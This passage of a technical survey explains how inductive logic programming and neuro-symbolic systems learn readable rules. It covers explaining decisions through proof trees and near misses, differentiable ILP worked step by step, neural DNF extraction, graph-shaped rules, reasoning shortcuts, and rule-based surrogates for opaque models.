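When Popper returns a hypothesis, it has proved that no smaller one within the language bias fits the examples. If it finishes without a solution, none exists within those limits, and the user knows that the predicates, the limits or the labels need to change. ALBI offers neither guarantee. Its rules fit the training examples, because Prolog has checked them, but a shorter rule may exist. If it fails after 20 rounds, the task may be impossible, or the model may have failed to generate a solution that exists. Benterki and colleagues also warn that results may be hard to reproduce when a provider changes its model. The final shortening step can make the rules worse where negative examples are scarce, as it did in one program analysis task.

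The difference matters when someone asks why the system chose this rule and not a simpler one. A completed search by Popper shows that no simpler rule fits the examples, while a search by a language model shows only that none has been found.

In practice the gap is narrower, because Popper gives its proof only if it finishes. In the experiments with Shrinker, plain Popper often reached the one-hour limit, and then it returns the best hypothesis so far without any guarantee. Batzoglou's results suggest using both methods in turn, since an exact solver and the language models each solved problems that the other missed. Running the solver first and giving the models only the problems it left unsolved raised the success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points over using the models on everything, with 8% to 47% fewer calls to them.

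## How do the rules explain a single decision?

A rule classifies a molecule when the system finds atoms in the molecule that satisfy every condition in the rule's body. The record of that match is a proof of the prediction, and explaining the prediction mostly means presenting the proof in a form people can follow. The proof is not enough to answer some questions, such as why a molecule did not get a label or what would have changed the outcome.

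### From a rule to a proof tree

Putting `methanol`, `m1` and `m2` in place of the variables M, X and Y turns the rule for primary alcohols into a statement about one molecule:

```
primary_alcohol(methanol) :- has_atom(methanol, m1), carbon(m1),
                             has_at_least_2_hs(m1), has_bond_to(m1, m2),
                             oxygen(m2), has_1_hs(m2).
```

*Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) calls such a statement a local explanation. Its head is the prediction, and its body follows from the learned rules and the background knowledge. The rules with their variables still in place are the global explanation, which describes the whole class.

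Every condition here is a fact on methanol's list, so the proof has only one step. Finzel and colleagues work through a deeper example, in which Aleph learns which living beings track down which others. With longer variable names, its two rules are:

```
tracks_down(Hunter, Target) :- is(Hunter, carnivore), is(Target, herbivore).
tracks_down(Hunter, Target) :- is(Hunter, herbivore), is(Target, plant).
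```

The system predicts that Bobby, a rabbit, will track down a dandelion. No fact on the list states that Bobby is a herbivore, so the background rules have to derive it, and the proof becomes a tree:

```
Bobby tracks down the dandelion
    because Bobby is a herbivore
        because Bobby is a rabbit, and rabbits are herbivores
    and the dandelion is a plant
```

The user first sees the top layer of the explanation and can then ask about any line in it. Finzel and colleagues call this a drill-down. The drill-down ends at a fact, where the user can ask for a picture instead. A fixed template produces the sentences by putting "because" between each statement and the ones below it.

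### The pyrazole example

Pyrazoles are molecules built on a ring of five atoms in which two neighbouring atoms are nitrogen. The rule that Flügel and Mossakowski obtained for them is short:

```
chebi_26410(V0) :- has_atom(V0, V1), bAROMATIC(V1, V2), n(V2), n(V1).
```

The head is the class's catalogue number, and `bAROMATIC` stands for the kind of bond found in rings such as benzene. Their program translates the rule into English roughly as follows: a compound is a pyrazole if it is a diazole and has two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond.

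For the molecule N-methylpyrazole, a tool called xclingo traces which atoms took the place of the rule's variables, in this case atoms 2 and 6. The system highlights both atoms in a drawing of the molecule and lists four conditions: atom 2 is a nitrogen, atom 6 is a nitrogen, an aromatic bond joins them, and the molecule is a diazole. It marks the last condition "not verified".

A chemist can check the three statements about atoms against the drawing. The condition about diazoles comes from the neural network, not from the learned rule, and the translation program adds it to the text.

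The rule depends heavily on the network to identify diazoles correctly. Popper learned the rule by comparing pyrazoles with their closest relatives, mainly other diazoles, so the rule contains only what separates pyrazoles from those. Pyridazine, a six-atom ring with two neighbouring nitrogens, is not a pyrazole but also meets the rule's conditions on atoms, so only the network can exclude it. If the network mistook pyridazine for a diazole, the explanation would contain three true statements about atoms and a false one about the class, and a user who asked why the molecule was a diazole would get no answer. The mark "not verified" shows which statement the reader has to accept from the network without proof.

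### Why not?

A system can prove that methanol is a primary alcohol by finding one rule and one choice of atoms that satisfies it. To prove that propan-2-ol is not a primary alcohol, it has to show that no choice of atoms satisfies any rule for the class, so it must rule out the two end carbons as well as the middle one.

s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a question to the facts, constructs such proofs automatically. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how it writes additional rules for the opposite of each conclusion. From the rule `p :- a, b` it derives

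```
not p :- not a.
not p :- a, not b.
```

If a rule's body contains variables that are not in its head, like X and Y in the alcohol rule, s(CASP) must prove that the body fails for all their values.

Such an answer is complete, but much of it may be beside the point. Someone who asks why propan-2-ol is not a primary alcohol probably doesn't care about the end carbons. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, cite an argument by Tim Miller that people who ask "why X?" usually mean "why X and not Y?". *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) gives a formal answer to questions of this kind in a related logic. It divides the answer into what the two cases share, what holds only for the positive case, and which existing facts conflict with the missing ones. Applied to methanol and propan-2-ol, that gives:

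- **Shared:** a carbon with a bond to an oxygen that has one hydrogen.
- **Only in methanol:** that carbon has at least two hydrogens.
- **Conflict:** in propan-2-ol, that carbon has exactly one.

Here the user chose the comparison. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, wrote an algorithm, GENME, that looks for a good one. It searches for a near miss, a case that just fails to belong to the class. Their example is a family tree in which Ian is the father of Tom and Tom is the father of Kate. The learned rule is

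```
grandfather(A, B) :- male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B).
```

with A = Ian, C = Tom and B = Kate. GENME replaces a condition with its opposite and searches the data for people who satisfy the changed rule. Changing `male` to `female` leads to Jodie, Tom's mother, and to the explanation that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is female. Only one variable has a new value, so this is a near miss of degree 1. Changing both `parent` conditions to `child` leads to Mat, who is Ian's grandson. Two variables change in that case, so the miss is less near. Of the 96 pairs of people for whom the relation does not hold, GENME found eight misses of this kind, and only Jodie and Kate had degree 1. When Rabold and colleagues surveyed 73 people, the participants rated near misses as the most helpful type of explanation for understanding what a concept excludes.

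The user has to tell GENME which predicates are opposites, and the ranking works only if cases share parts. Ian's and Jodie's families overlap, but two molecules share no atoms. Every variable would therefore change between methanol and any other molecule, and propan-2-ol would rank no nearer to methanol than a steroid that satisfied the same changed rule.

A useful explanation for someone who has been refused a loan shows what would have to be different for them to get it. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) presents CoGS, a system that finds a path from a negative decision to a positive one, changing one attribute at each step. It takes into account that changing one attribute may cause another to change. Sometimes a rule would have to change instead of the facts of the case. In an example by Eiter and colleagues, the rules allow a donkey either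 to become a musician or to be sold, and bar donkeys over 21 from being musicians. To explain why a 25-year-old donkey was sold and did not become a musician, their approach identifies the age limit as the rule that would have to be removed.

### Rules with exceptions

Many useful rules hold only by default, such as the rule that birds fly, which fails for penguins. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017) introduced the FOLD algorithm, which learns the default and its exceptions separately. Suppose the birds Tweety and Et fly, while Kitty the cat and Polly the penguin do not, and the background knowledge includes the rule that penguins are birds.

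1. FOLD starts with the rule that everything flies.
2. It adds the condition that best separates the positives from the negatives, which is `bird(X)`. This excludes Kitty but not Polly.
3. No further condition helps, so FOLD swaps the remaining examples. Polly becomes the positive example and Tweety and Et become the negatives.
4. It calls itself on this new task, finds that the exceptions are penguins, and attaches the result to the original rule.

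```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The name `ab0` stands for "abnormal". Since step 4 runs the whole algorithm again, exceptions can have exceptions of their own.

Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, made the method fast enough for large tables and added a setting for how many negatives a default may cover before its exceptions take over. They applied it to census records of 32,561 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With this setting at zero, the program produced hundreds of rules. At 0.5 it produced 13. With simpler names, the one that handles most people who are not married is

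```
low_income(P) :- not married_to_civilian(P), not ab4(P), not ab5(P).
```

Wang and Gupta ran s(CASP) on these rules for person 30, who is 18 years old. The resulting tree gives three reasons for predicting a low income. The first is that "there is no evidence that" this person is married to a civilian. There is also no evidence that `ab4` applies, because the person has no capital gains, or that the exception `ab5` applies, because the person has too little education.

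All three reasons are absences of evidence. The word `not` in these rules means negation as failure, so `not p` is true whenever the system cannot prove p. The condition on marital status would therefore also hold for a married person whose marital status was missing from the table. The wording "no evidence" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the person is unmarried. s(CASP) also has a stricter negation, written `-p`, which requires a fact or rule establishing that p is false. A rule that used it would not apply to someone whose marital status was missing.

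Some tools leave negated conditions out of their explanations. In an example by Eiter and colleagues, a donkey is sold if it is old and not a musician. The tool xASP2 shows "not a musician" as an assumption in its graph, while xclingo's graph shows only that the animal is a donkey and is old.

### An example from criminal law

Exceptions are everywhere in law. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into ASP by hand and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments. Their rule for theft by snatching is

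```
theft_snatch(R, V) :- theft(R, V, C), res_violence(R, C),
                      not person_violence(R, V).
```

R is the offender, V the victim and C the stolen object. Force against the object makes the act snatch theft, but violence against the person makes it robbery. The system can therefore prove snatch theft only if it has no proof of violence against the victim. A defence lawyer would want to know whether the court had rejected evidence of violence or nobody had entered any. An xclingo tree would omit this condition, as in the donkey example. Dovier and colleagues also use xASP, which helps with this omission.

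In an xclingo example, a man called Carlo has injured a woman called Beatrice. The top line of the explanation tree is "It is evident that Carlo (perpetrator) caused injuries to Beatrice (victim)". The lines below it list the skin lesion that Carlo caused and the intent to harm. The programmers wrote the phrase "it is evident that" as part of the rule's label, and the proof doesn't measure how evident the injury is.

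The system handles three legal difficulties in ways that affect its explanations:

- **Precedent.** Past judgments are only suggestions in Italian law. When a rule learned from judgments applies, the output therefore includes a marker, `using_judgment`, to distinguish it from a result that rests on the code alone.
- **Conflicting rulings.** A court in Bari treated neck pain as mere pain in 2022, although Italy's highest court had classed it as an illness in 2008. One ruling is newer and the other has higher authority, so the system reports a contradiction.
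- **Vague terms.** The line between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how tightly an object was attached to the victim's body. The system generates a separate scenario for each degree of tightness, and a judge can compare them.

Much of the work behind the explanations was manual. People encoded the articles and, for theft and robbery, also wrote the 11 candidate rules ILASP could choose from. For battery and personal injury, Dovier and colleagues tried both a list of 21 candidates and a general language bias that allowed 93,996. Learning took a quarter of a second with the list and about nine minutes with the general bias.

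### What a readable model allows before use

A proof tree explains a decision after it is made, but if the whole model is readable, people can also find problems before it makes any decisions. Among Wang and Gupta's 13 income rules, one applies only to people in farming or fishing who are exactly 63, and another depends on `fnlwgt`, a weight that the census assigns to each record to make the sample match the population. Neither looks like a real cause of low income. None of the 13 rules uses sex or race, so changing a person's recorded sex or race cannot change the prediction. The rules that an older program, RIPPER, learned from the same data do include the conditions `sex=Female` and `race=White`.

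Wang and Gupta point out that users can correct such rules by hand without retraining. But they go too far in suggesting that this deals with any bias in the data. For example, marital status remains in the rules, and it may be related to sex in ways that users can't see from any single line.

Logic can also be used to check a requirement for every possible case. One such requirement is that every carnivore tracks down every rabbit. If some carnivore did not track down some rabbit, this would contradict the first `tracks_down` rule, because rabbits are herbivores. The requirement therefore holds for all animals, including untested ones. A zoologist might see this result as a reason to reject the model.

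Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, compared ILP with neural networks on this and five other properties, mostly by reviewing earlier research:

| Property | ILP | Neural networks | Limits of ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building in requirements | Users add them to the background knowledge | Training mostly imposes soft penalties | Human values are hard to express in logic |
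| Robustness to changed input | Renaming predicates or repeating examples makes no difference | Small changes often do little, but deliberately chosen ones can do a lot | Reversing one label can change the whole program |
| Control over assumptions | Users limit predicates, rule shapes and length | Users choose the architecture, but other assumptions are poorly understood | Very tight limits amount to writing the answer by hand |
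| Formal checks | Often easy in practice | Hard even for simple properties | The worst case is intractable for both |
| Editing | Users add or remove rules | Users have little control over what changes | New rules must be consistent with the old ones |
| Transparency | People can read the model | Explaining the model is a research field of its own | Complex programs are harder to follow |

The entry on repeated examples does not hold for every learner. A learner that minimises description length (MDL) may switch to a longer hypothesis when examples are repeated, unless it removes the copies first.

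Leech and colleagues also explain why few people use ILP for these reasons. It needs data already in symbolic form, and it performs far worse than neural networks on almost all tasks. Neural networks have even taken over areas such as chemistry, where ILP once did well. This may partly reflect investment, since Leech and colleagues counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide and about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory. Combining the two methods tends to lose the properties in the table, and the unverified diazole is a small example of this. They suggest a more modest role for ILP, which is to learn rules from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. People would check these rules and then pass them on to another system as requirements.

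### What a proof leaves out

A proof from the rules that made the prediction is faithful, but it can still be a poor explanation, for several reasons.

A decision may have more than one proof. Arias and colleagues give the example of Peter, a short-sighted student, for whom a medical program does not recommend laser surgery. Two conditions rule it out: Peter is short of money, and the program has already assigned him corrective lenses. Either is sufficient, but s(CASP) reports only the shortage of money because that condition comes first in the rule. Swapping the two conditions would give Peter a different reason for the same decision. Reporting every proof is often impractical. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (2020), which introduced xclingo, notes that the number of proofs can grow exponentially. If each of 20 steps in an argument has two possible justifications, there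 are over a million complete proofs.

Even a single proof can be too long. FOLD-R, the predecessor of FOLD-R++, produced nearly 600 rules for the census data. A computer can trace any prediction through these rules, and a positive prediction may need only a few of them. But fully explaining why the model did not predict a class requires showing that every rule for that class fails. Eiter and colleagues consider shorter, higher-level explanations of large programs an open problem.

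A predicate may also stand in for a different property. The class of 6β-hydroxy steroids requires a particular spatial arrangement, called β, at one position in the molecule. Flügel and Mossakowski's learner had no predicate for β, only the codes R and S from a different naming system, which do not consistently match β. Most of the 6β steroids in their data have code R, so they accept a rule that tests for R as good. A steroid with code R and the wrong arrangement would get the wrong label, even though every line of its proof would be true. The risk is greater when a neural network supplies the basic facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system reaches correct labels through concepts that do not mean what their names suggest.

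A proof also doesn't show why the system learned this rule and not another. Flügel and Mossakowski ran Popper on the same steroids with different penalties. When missed positives were penalised three times as heavily as false alarms, Popper learned the rule mentioned earlier, which ignores the spatial arrangement. With the penalties reversed, the rule included the arrangement but also required a neighbouring atom to have two hydrogens, which has nothing to do with the definition. One molecule could satisfy both rules and get two different explanations, each correct for its own model. Neither proof shows that the difference comes from the penalties. Leech and colleagues note that a user could in principle follow an ILP system's search, because each step is a readable change to a rule, but that this becomes impractical over thousands of steps.

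## Can a neural network learn such rules from raw data?

The rules in the earlier sections start from facts such as `carbon(m1)`, which a person or a program has already written down. Raw data contain no such facts, since a photograph is a grid of brightness values and a heart recording is a list of voltages. Something has to turn these values into symbols first, and the result is often uncertain. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may give a picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 2, 0.1 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 5. A classical ILP system cannot use these probabilities, because a fact is either on its list or not.

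Wrong labels are a further problem for classical ILP. MaxSynth and similar systems can tolerate some of them, but they still need symbols.

Neural networks can learn rules from raw data, but the rules that people can read are usually less accurate than the network they came from. The predicates in these rules also do not always mean what their names suggest.

### Differentiable ILP, step by step

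*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced differentiable ILP, which replaces the yes-or-no choice of rules with numerical weights that gradient descent can adjust a little at a time.

One of their small examples is easier to follow with towns and roads. One-way roads lead from a to b, from b to c and from c to d, and the task is to learn which towns one can reach from which. The right answer is

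```
reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Z), reach(Z, Y).
```

The system works as follows:

1. It writes out all candidate rules that fit the user's templates. A template fixes how many extra variables a rule may have and whether it may refer to `reach` itself. Every predicate gets two rules, and every rule has two conditions, which may be the same one twice. Here 8 rules fit the first template and 58 fit the second, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible pairs.
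2. It gives each pair a weight w. The softmax function turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1, by dividing e^w for each pair by the sum of e^w over all pairs.
3. It applies all the pairs at once to facts with truth values between 0 and 1, and averages their conclusions by probability. It repeats this a fixed number of times, so that the conclusions of one round feed into the next.
4. It compares the results with the labels. A positive example with truth value v adds −ln v to the loss, and a negative one adds −ln(1 − v). Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss.
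5. After 6,000 training steps it rounds, keeping the rules with a probability above 0.1 and dropping the others.

Within a rule, "and" means multiplying the truth values of the conditions. If the extra variable can take several values, the largest product is the truth value. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate this with the rule `r(X, Y) :- p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)`, where Z is the extra variable. For r(a, a), Z = a gives 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 and Z = b gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the truth value is 0.18.

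Now suppose that, partway through training on the towns, only two pairs have any noticeable probability. The correct pair has 0.6. The other has 0.4 and differs in its second rule, `reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Y), reach(Y, X)`, which adds nothing, so this pair derives only direct roads. Three rounds of inference give these truth values:

| Round | reach(a, b) | reach(a, c) | reach(a, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
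| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In round 2, the correct pair derives reach(a, c) with value 1 and the other pair derives it with value 0, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Round 3 produces 0.6 again, and the system combines the old value x and the new value y as x + y − xy, which gives 0.84. reach(a, d) depends on reach(b, d), which is only 0.6 after round 2, so its value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

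Since d is reachable from a, this example adds −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02 to the loss. If the correct pair had a probability of 0.8, the truth value would be 0.64 and the loss 0.45. Gradient descent therefore moves probability towards the correct pair. Once that pair has nearly all the probability, rounding changes almost nothing. Evans and Grefenstette report that this happened on all their error-free tasks, unless training got stuck.

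Differentiable ILP got stuck in some runs when it was tested on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, families and graphs, with 200 random starts for each. It learned "less than" in every run, but learned which numbers are divisible by three in only 10% of runs. A user can deal with this by running the program many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. With this method, differentiable ILP solved all 20 tasks, while Metagol solved 17 and ran out of time on the other three. The training data for divisibility covered only the numbers from 0 to 6, yet the rules from the successful runs hold for numbers of any size.

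The method also tolerated some wrong labels. With 10% of the examples mislabelled, the mean squared error was 0.005 or less on five of six tasks. With 20%, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

The main limitation is memory. For every pair of rules, the system needs a truth value for every possible fact and every choice of the extra variable. Evans and Grefenstette's formula for the largest part of this is 3 × (possible facts) × (constants) × (pairs). With four towns there are 33 possible facts, counting one that is always false, and the formula gives about 184,000 numbers. With 100 towns it gives 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, so 25 times as many towns take about 15,000 times as much memory. This is why Evans and Grefenstette tested only small problems and limited predicates to two arguments at most.

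### Layers that behave like AND and OR

Many later designs give each possible condition a weight and build the rule during training, rather than listing complete rules. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) stores each rule as a row of a matrix, with one number per condition. The learner in *ANDRE* (2026) also works without templates, and can include, negate or leave out each predicate to a degree.

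Neural DNF models use a layer of AND nodes followed by a layer of OR nodes. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives, each consisting of conditions joined by "and". An input is 1 if a condition is true and −1 if it is false. A node with weights w₁, w₂, … outputs

tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a positive output counts as true. For an AND node, β is the largest weight minus the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. For an OR node, β is the same number with the opposite sign.

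If an AND node has two conditions, each with weight 6, then β = 6 − 12 = −6. When both conditions are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the node is true. When one is false, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 and the node is false. With β = 6, one true condition would be enough to make the node true. A negative weight negates its condition, and a weight of zero removes it.

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, turn such a network into rules by removing weights that matter little, retraining the others, rounding them to 6, 0 or −6, and reading the rules from the remaining weights. They tested this method on up to 200 bird species and on space shuttle reports with up to 22 kinds of anomaly. The networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, but beyond 20 species, rounding reduced their performance more and more. FastLAS, a symbolic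 learner, failed with 200 species and on all the shuttle tasks.

The bird task is also easier than it sounds. The network received attributes that crowd workers had recorded, such as bill shape, rather than photographs. The preprocessing gave every bird of a species the same list of attributes, so the network had to tell apart 200 lists rather than thousands of individual birds.

Rounding causes losses because it discards differences in how much each condition matters. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the example of an AND node with five conditions whose weights have magnitudes 6, 2, 2, 2 and 6, so β = 6 − 18 = −12. The node is true when both conditions with weight 6 hold and at least two of the three with weight 2 do. Rounding every weight to 6 produces a rule that requires all five conditions. That rule agrees with the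 node on 29 of the 32 possible inputs but misses three of the four for which the node is true.

Three rules, each without one of the light conditions, reproduce the node exactly. Baugh and colleagues prove that any AND node with true-or-false inputs can be split into rules this way. On ten datasets, their extracted rules performed more like the original networks than rules from plain rounding did. The rules may still not match the whole network exactly, because they usually round the OR layer as before. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) considers a stricter formula for β, which allows smaller differences in importance but makes training harder.

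### Rules from raw signals

*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) presents NeurRL, a system that needs no ready-made attributes. It cuts each recording into short overlapping pieces, compresses each piece with a small network, and groups similar pieces into clusters, which it treats as patterns. It also divides the recording into about ten regions. A condition in a rule states that a certain pattern occurs in a certain region. NeurRL learns the clusters and the rules together, so classification errors also change the clusters.

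One rule for heart recordings, slightly simplified, is

```
positive :- pattern_2(X), region_1(X), pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y).
```

Gao and colleagues read the rule to mean that a recording probably belongs to the positive class if its signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between 30 and 40. Of the recordings that satisfied the rule, 83% were positive, and the rule covered 89% of all positives. A simpler rule for electricity demand requires only a low value around time points 18 and 19. Of the examples that satisfied it, 99% were positive, and it covered 90% of all positives.

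On 13 public sets of time series, the mean accuracy was

- 89.1% for the trained network,
- 84.2% for the rules extracted from it,
- 85.9% for SSSL, an older method that looks for telltale shapes in the signal, and
- 80.1% for a method that counts patterns without regard to their order.

The rules beat SSSL on only five of the 13 sets. Their scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Gao and colleagues measured each rule's precision on the test data and then kept the rules that did well.

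### Rules shaped like graphs

Many networks that learn relational rules can learn only chains, in which each condition leads from one variable to the next, as in "X's parent's brother is Y." They can't learn a rule such as "X and Y have the same mother and the same father," which needs two separate paths between the same two people. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) presents a system that can learn both kinds of rule.

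In GLIDR, the user chooses only the maximum number of variables. The system reserves a place for a condition between every two variables and uses a softmax to choose the predicate for each place. One option is a predicate that is always true, which has the same effect as leaving the place empty. For each variable, GLIDR keeps a list of the entities it could stand for, with a degree of belief for each. Information passes back and forth between the lists through the conditions, lowering the belief in entities that do not fit. If no entity is left for some variable, the rule fails.

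Johnson and colleagues tested GLIDR on completing collections of facts, with questions such as "who is the niece of this person?". They compared it with four other rule learners, Neural-LP, DRUM, NCRL and RNNLogic. The scores are the percentages of questions for which the right answer came first:

| System | Family relations | Alyawarra kinship terms | Medical concepts | General facts (Freebase) |
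|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDR, soft weights | 93.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 | 18.6 |
| GLIDR, extracted rules | 68.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 | not reported |
| DRUM | 91.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 | 25.5 |
| NCRL | 85.2 | 49.0 | 65.9 | 20.9 |
| RNNLogic, rules only | 79.2 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 20.8 |
| Neural-LP | 80.1 | 16.7 | 33.2 | 17.3 |

GLIDR with soft weights scores highest on the three smaller collections. It does poorly on Freebase, the largest, where ranking the answers took about 40 hours on four powerful graphics processors. The extracted rules score 12 to 25 points lower than the soft weights. On family relations, they score below every other system in the table. That comparison is not quite fair to GLIDR's rules, because the scores for other differentiable systems, such as DRUM, come from soft weights.

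An extracted rule for "niece" shows where some of the accuracy goes:

```
niece(X, Y) :- niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z).
```

The rule concludes that X is Y's niece if X is the niece of Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition makes Y male, so the rule never applies to aunts, even though it mentions them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the soft model mixed a rule for aunts with a rule for uncles. Extraction has to turn this mixture into definite conditions.

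A user therefore has to choose between the soft network, which the extracted rules only approximate, and the rules themselves, which explain their own predictions but make more errors.

### A rule learner trained in advance

Most of these systems need retraining for every new task. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* presents the Neural Rule Inducer, which trains once on random formulas and then proposes rules for new datasets without further training. It can do this because it describes each condition by statistics instead of column names, such as how often the condition holds among the positive and the negative examples. It learns which statistics indicate that a condition belongs in a rule.

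It does not work on raw data. Every input has to be true or false, so a measurement such as age becomes "above the median" or "not above the median". The rules also contain no variables for objects, so they cannot express that a certain carbon is bonded to a certain oxygen.

On 14 public datasets, its mean accuracy was 69.7%. The methods that trained on each dataset separately did better, with 82.7% for an additive model called EBM, 81.6% for a neural DNF model, 79.8% for a decision tree and 75.5% for the rule learner RIPPER. The Neural Rule Inducer came first only on a diabetes dataset, with the rule

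```
diabetes :- glucose_above_median, age_above_median.
```

Its accuracy there was 68.0%, little better than the roughly 65% from always predicting "no diabetes". On breast cancer data, it reached 88.3% with a rule that requires above-median values for cell size, cell shape and bare nuclei.

In tests with made-up data, the author knew the true rule and could check whether the system had found it. It recovered 99.5% of rules with a single condition, but only 24.0% of those with four alternatives of three conditions each. Prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100%, so the system often found a rule that predicted well but was not the one that had produced the labels. Its strength is handling noisy labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 70.3% for RIPPER.

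### Label leakage

Evans and Grefenstette also applied differentiable ILP to pictures of handwritten digits. In one task, the system was given two pictures and learned to tell whether the first digit was smaller than the second. It still did well when 70% of the possible digit pairs never appeared in training, while an ordinary network got steadily worse as more pairs were missing.

But the system did not learn from pixels alone, because a separate network had already learned to recognise the digits from thousands of labelled pictures. The rule learner received "this is probably a 3" and only had to work out how 3 relates to 4. Gao and colleagues use the term "explicit label leakage" for this dependence on labels for the concepts that the rules mention. The bird attributes are a similar case.

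Leakage makes the achievement look larger than it is, though it doesn't make the rules wrong. For many problems, such as an unfamiliar kind of signal, nobody has labelled the concepts. NeurRL avoids leakage by clustering, so its patterns have numbers instead of names. A person has to look at the pieces in `pattern_2` and decide that they show a falling signal.

GLIDR can also learn its own predicates from pictures. Johnson and colleagues trained it together with an image network to recognise digits. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 with 64 learned predicates and 0.79 with 16. They found that one predicate, used heavily in the rule for "1", links the left edges of vertical lines to matching right edges. Most people would not guess this from the rule itself, and Johnson and colleagues say such rules are not directly interpretable.

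### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose, then, that the concepts have names but no labels of their own. A network looks at photographs of bottles in a chemical store. Some bottles have a flame symbol, some a skull, some both and some neither. The rules are correct and fixed in advance:

```
locked(B) :- flammable(B).
locked(B) :- toxic(B).
```

The network has to learn what `flammable` and `toxic` look like, but each training photograph is labeled only with whether the bottle belongs in the locked cabinet.

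| Symbols on the bottle | Locked cabinet? | Readings that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | neither |
| Flame | yes | flammable, toxic, or both |
| Skull | yes | flammable, toxic, or both |
| Flame and skull | yes | flammable, toxic, or both |

If the network treats all bottles with the same symbols alike, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the photographs give perfect answers, but only one is correct. In many of the others, a bottle of ethanol with a flame symbol goes into the cabinet "because it is toxic". This is a reasoning shortcut, where the rule and the answer are right but the reason is false. It causes errors when someone uses `toxic` in another rule, such as one about what to do after a spill.

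*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries. Swapping `flammable` and `toxic` leaves the pair of rules unchanged, so the labels cannot distinguish the two concepts. Similarly, a system that learns digits from sums may read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that meet a requirement of the form "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, a network that never reports that a bottle is toxic fully satisfies the requirement that every toxic bottle must have a warning label. The risk is greatest when there are few labeled examples and the network learns mostly from such requirements.

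A network has even more room for shortcuts when it learns the rules as well. Evans and Grefenstette found an early case when they let their system learn part of the digit recognition. The task was to recognise when one number comes just before another. The system read every digit n as 9 − n, so 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, and then used the rule for "comes just after". The two reversals cancelled out, so the answers were still correct, but anyone who assumed the system had read the digits correctly would have understood the rule backwards.

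Training on additional tasks can rule out some wrong readings. In the chemical store, suppose the network must also predict which bottles to keep away from flames, with the rule `no_flames(B) :- flammable(B)`. Bottles with only a skull now have one possible reading, and the other two kinds have two each, so 4 of the 27 readings remain. Labelling one bottle that has only a flame as "flammable, not toxic" leaves two. Also labelling one that has both symbols leaves only the correct reading. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* includes training on several tasks among its countermeasures.

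Real photographs are less tidy, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn both the concepts and how to get from concepts to answers. They worked out conditions under which a network must learn both correctly, but found that existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several countermeasures combined.

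*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports better results when the network compares new cases with prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. With very few concept labels, this clearly improved the learned concepts on two artificial tasks and on a task with real driving scenes. The method works best if cases of the same concept already lie close together in the network's internal representation. These tests come from a collection built to study shortcuts, so they don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary use. High accuracy does not rule out shortcuts, so to check for them a user has to compare the network's concepts with at least some labelled examples.

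## Can learned rules explain a model that is not made of rules?

An image classifier or a language model contains no rules for a user to read. ILP can still describe such a model from the outside, because an ILP system can learn from any labels, including the model's own answers. The recipe for building a surrogate has five steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the model on each input and record its answer.
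3. Describe each input by facts whose predicates people understand.
4. Give these facts to an ILP system, with the recorded answers in place of the true labels.
5. Compare the learned rules with the model on new inputs to measure their fidelity.

A good surrogate reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

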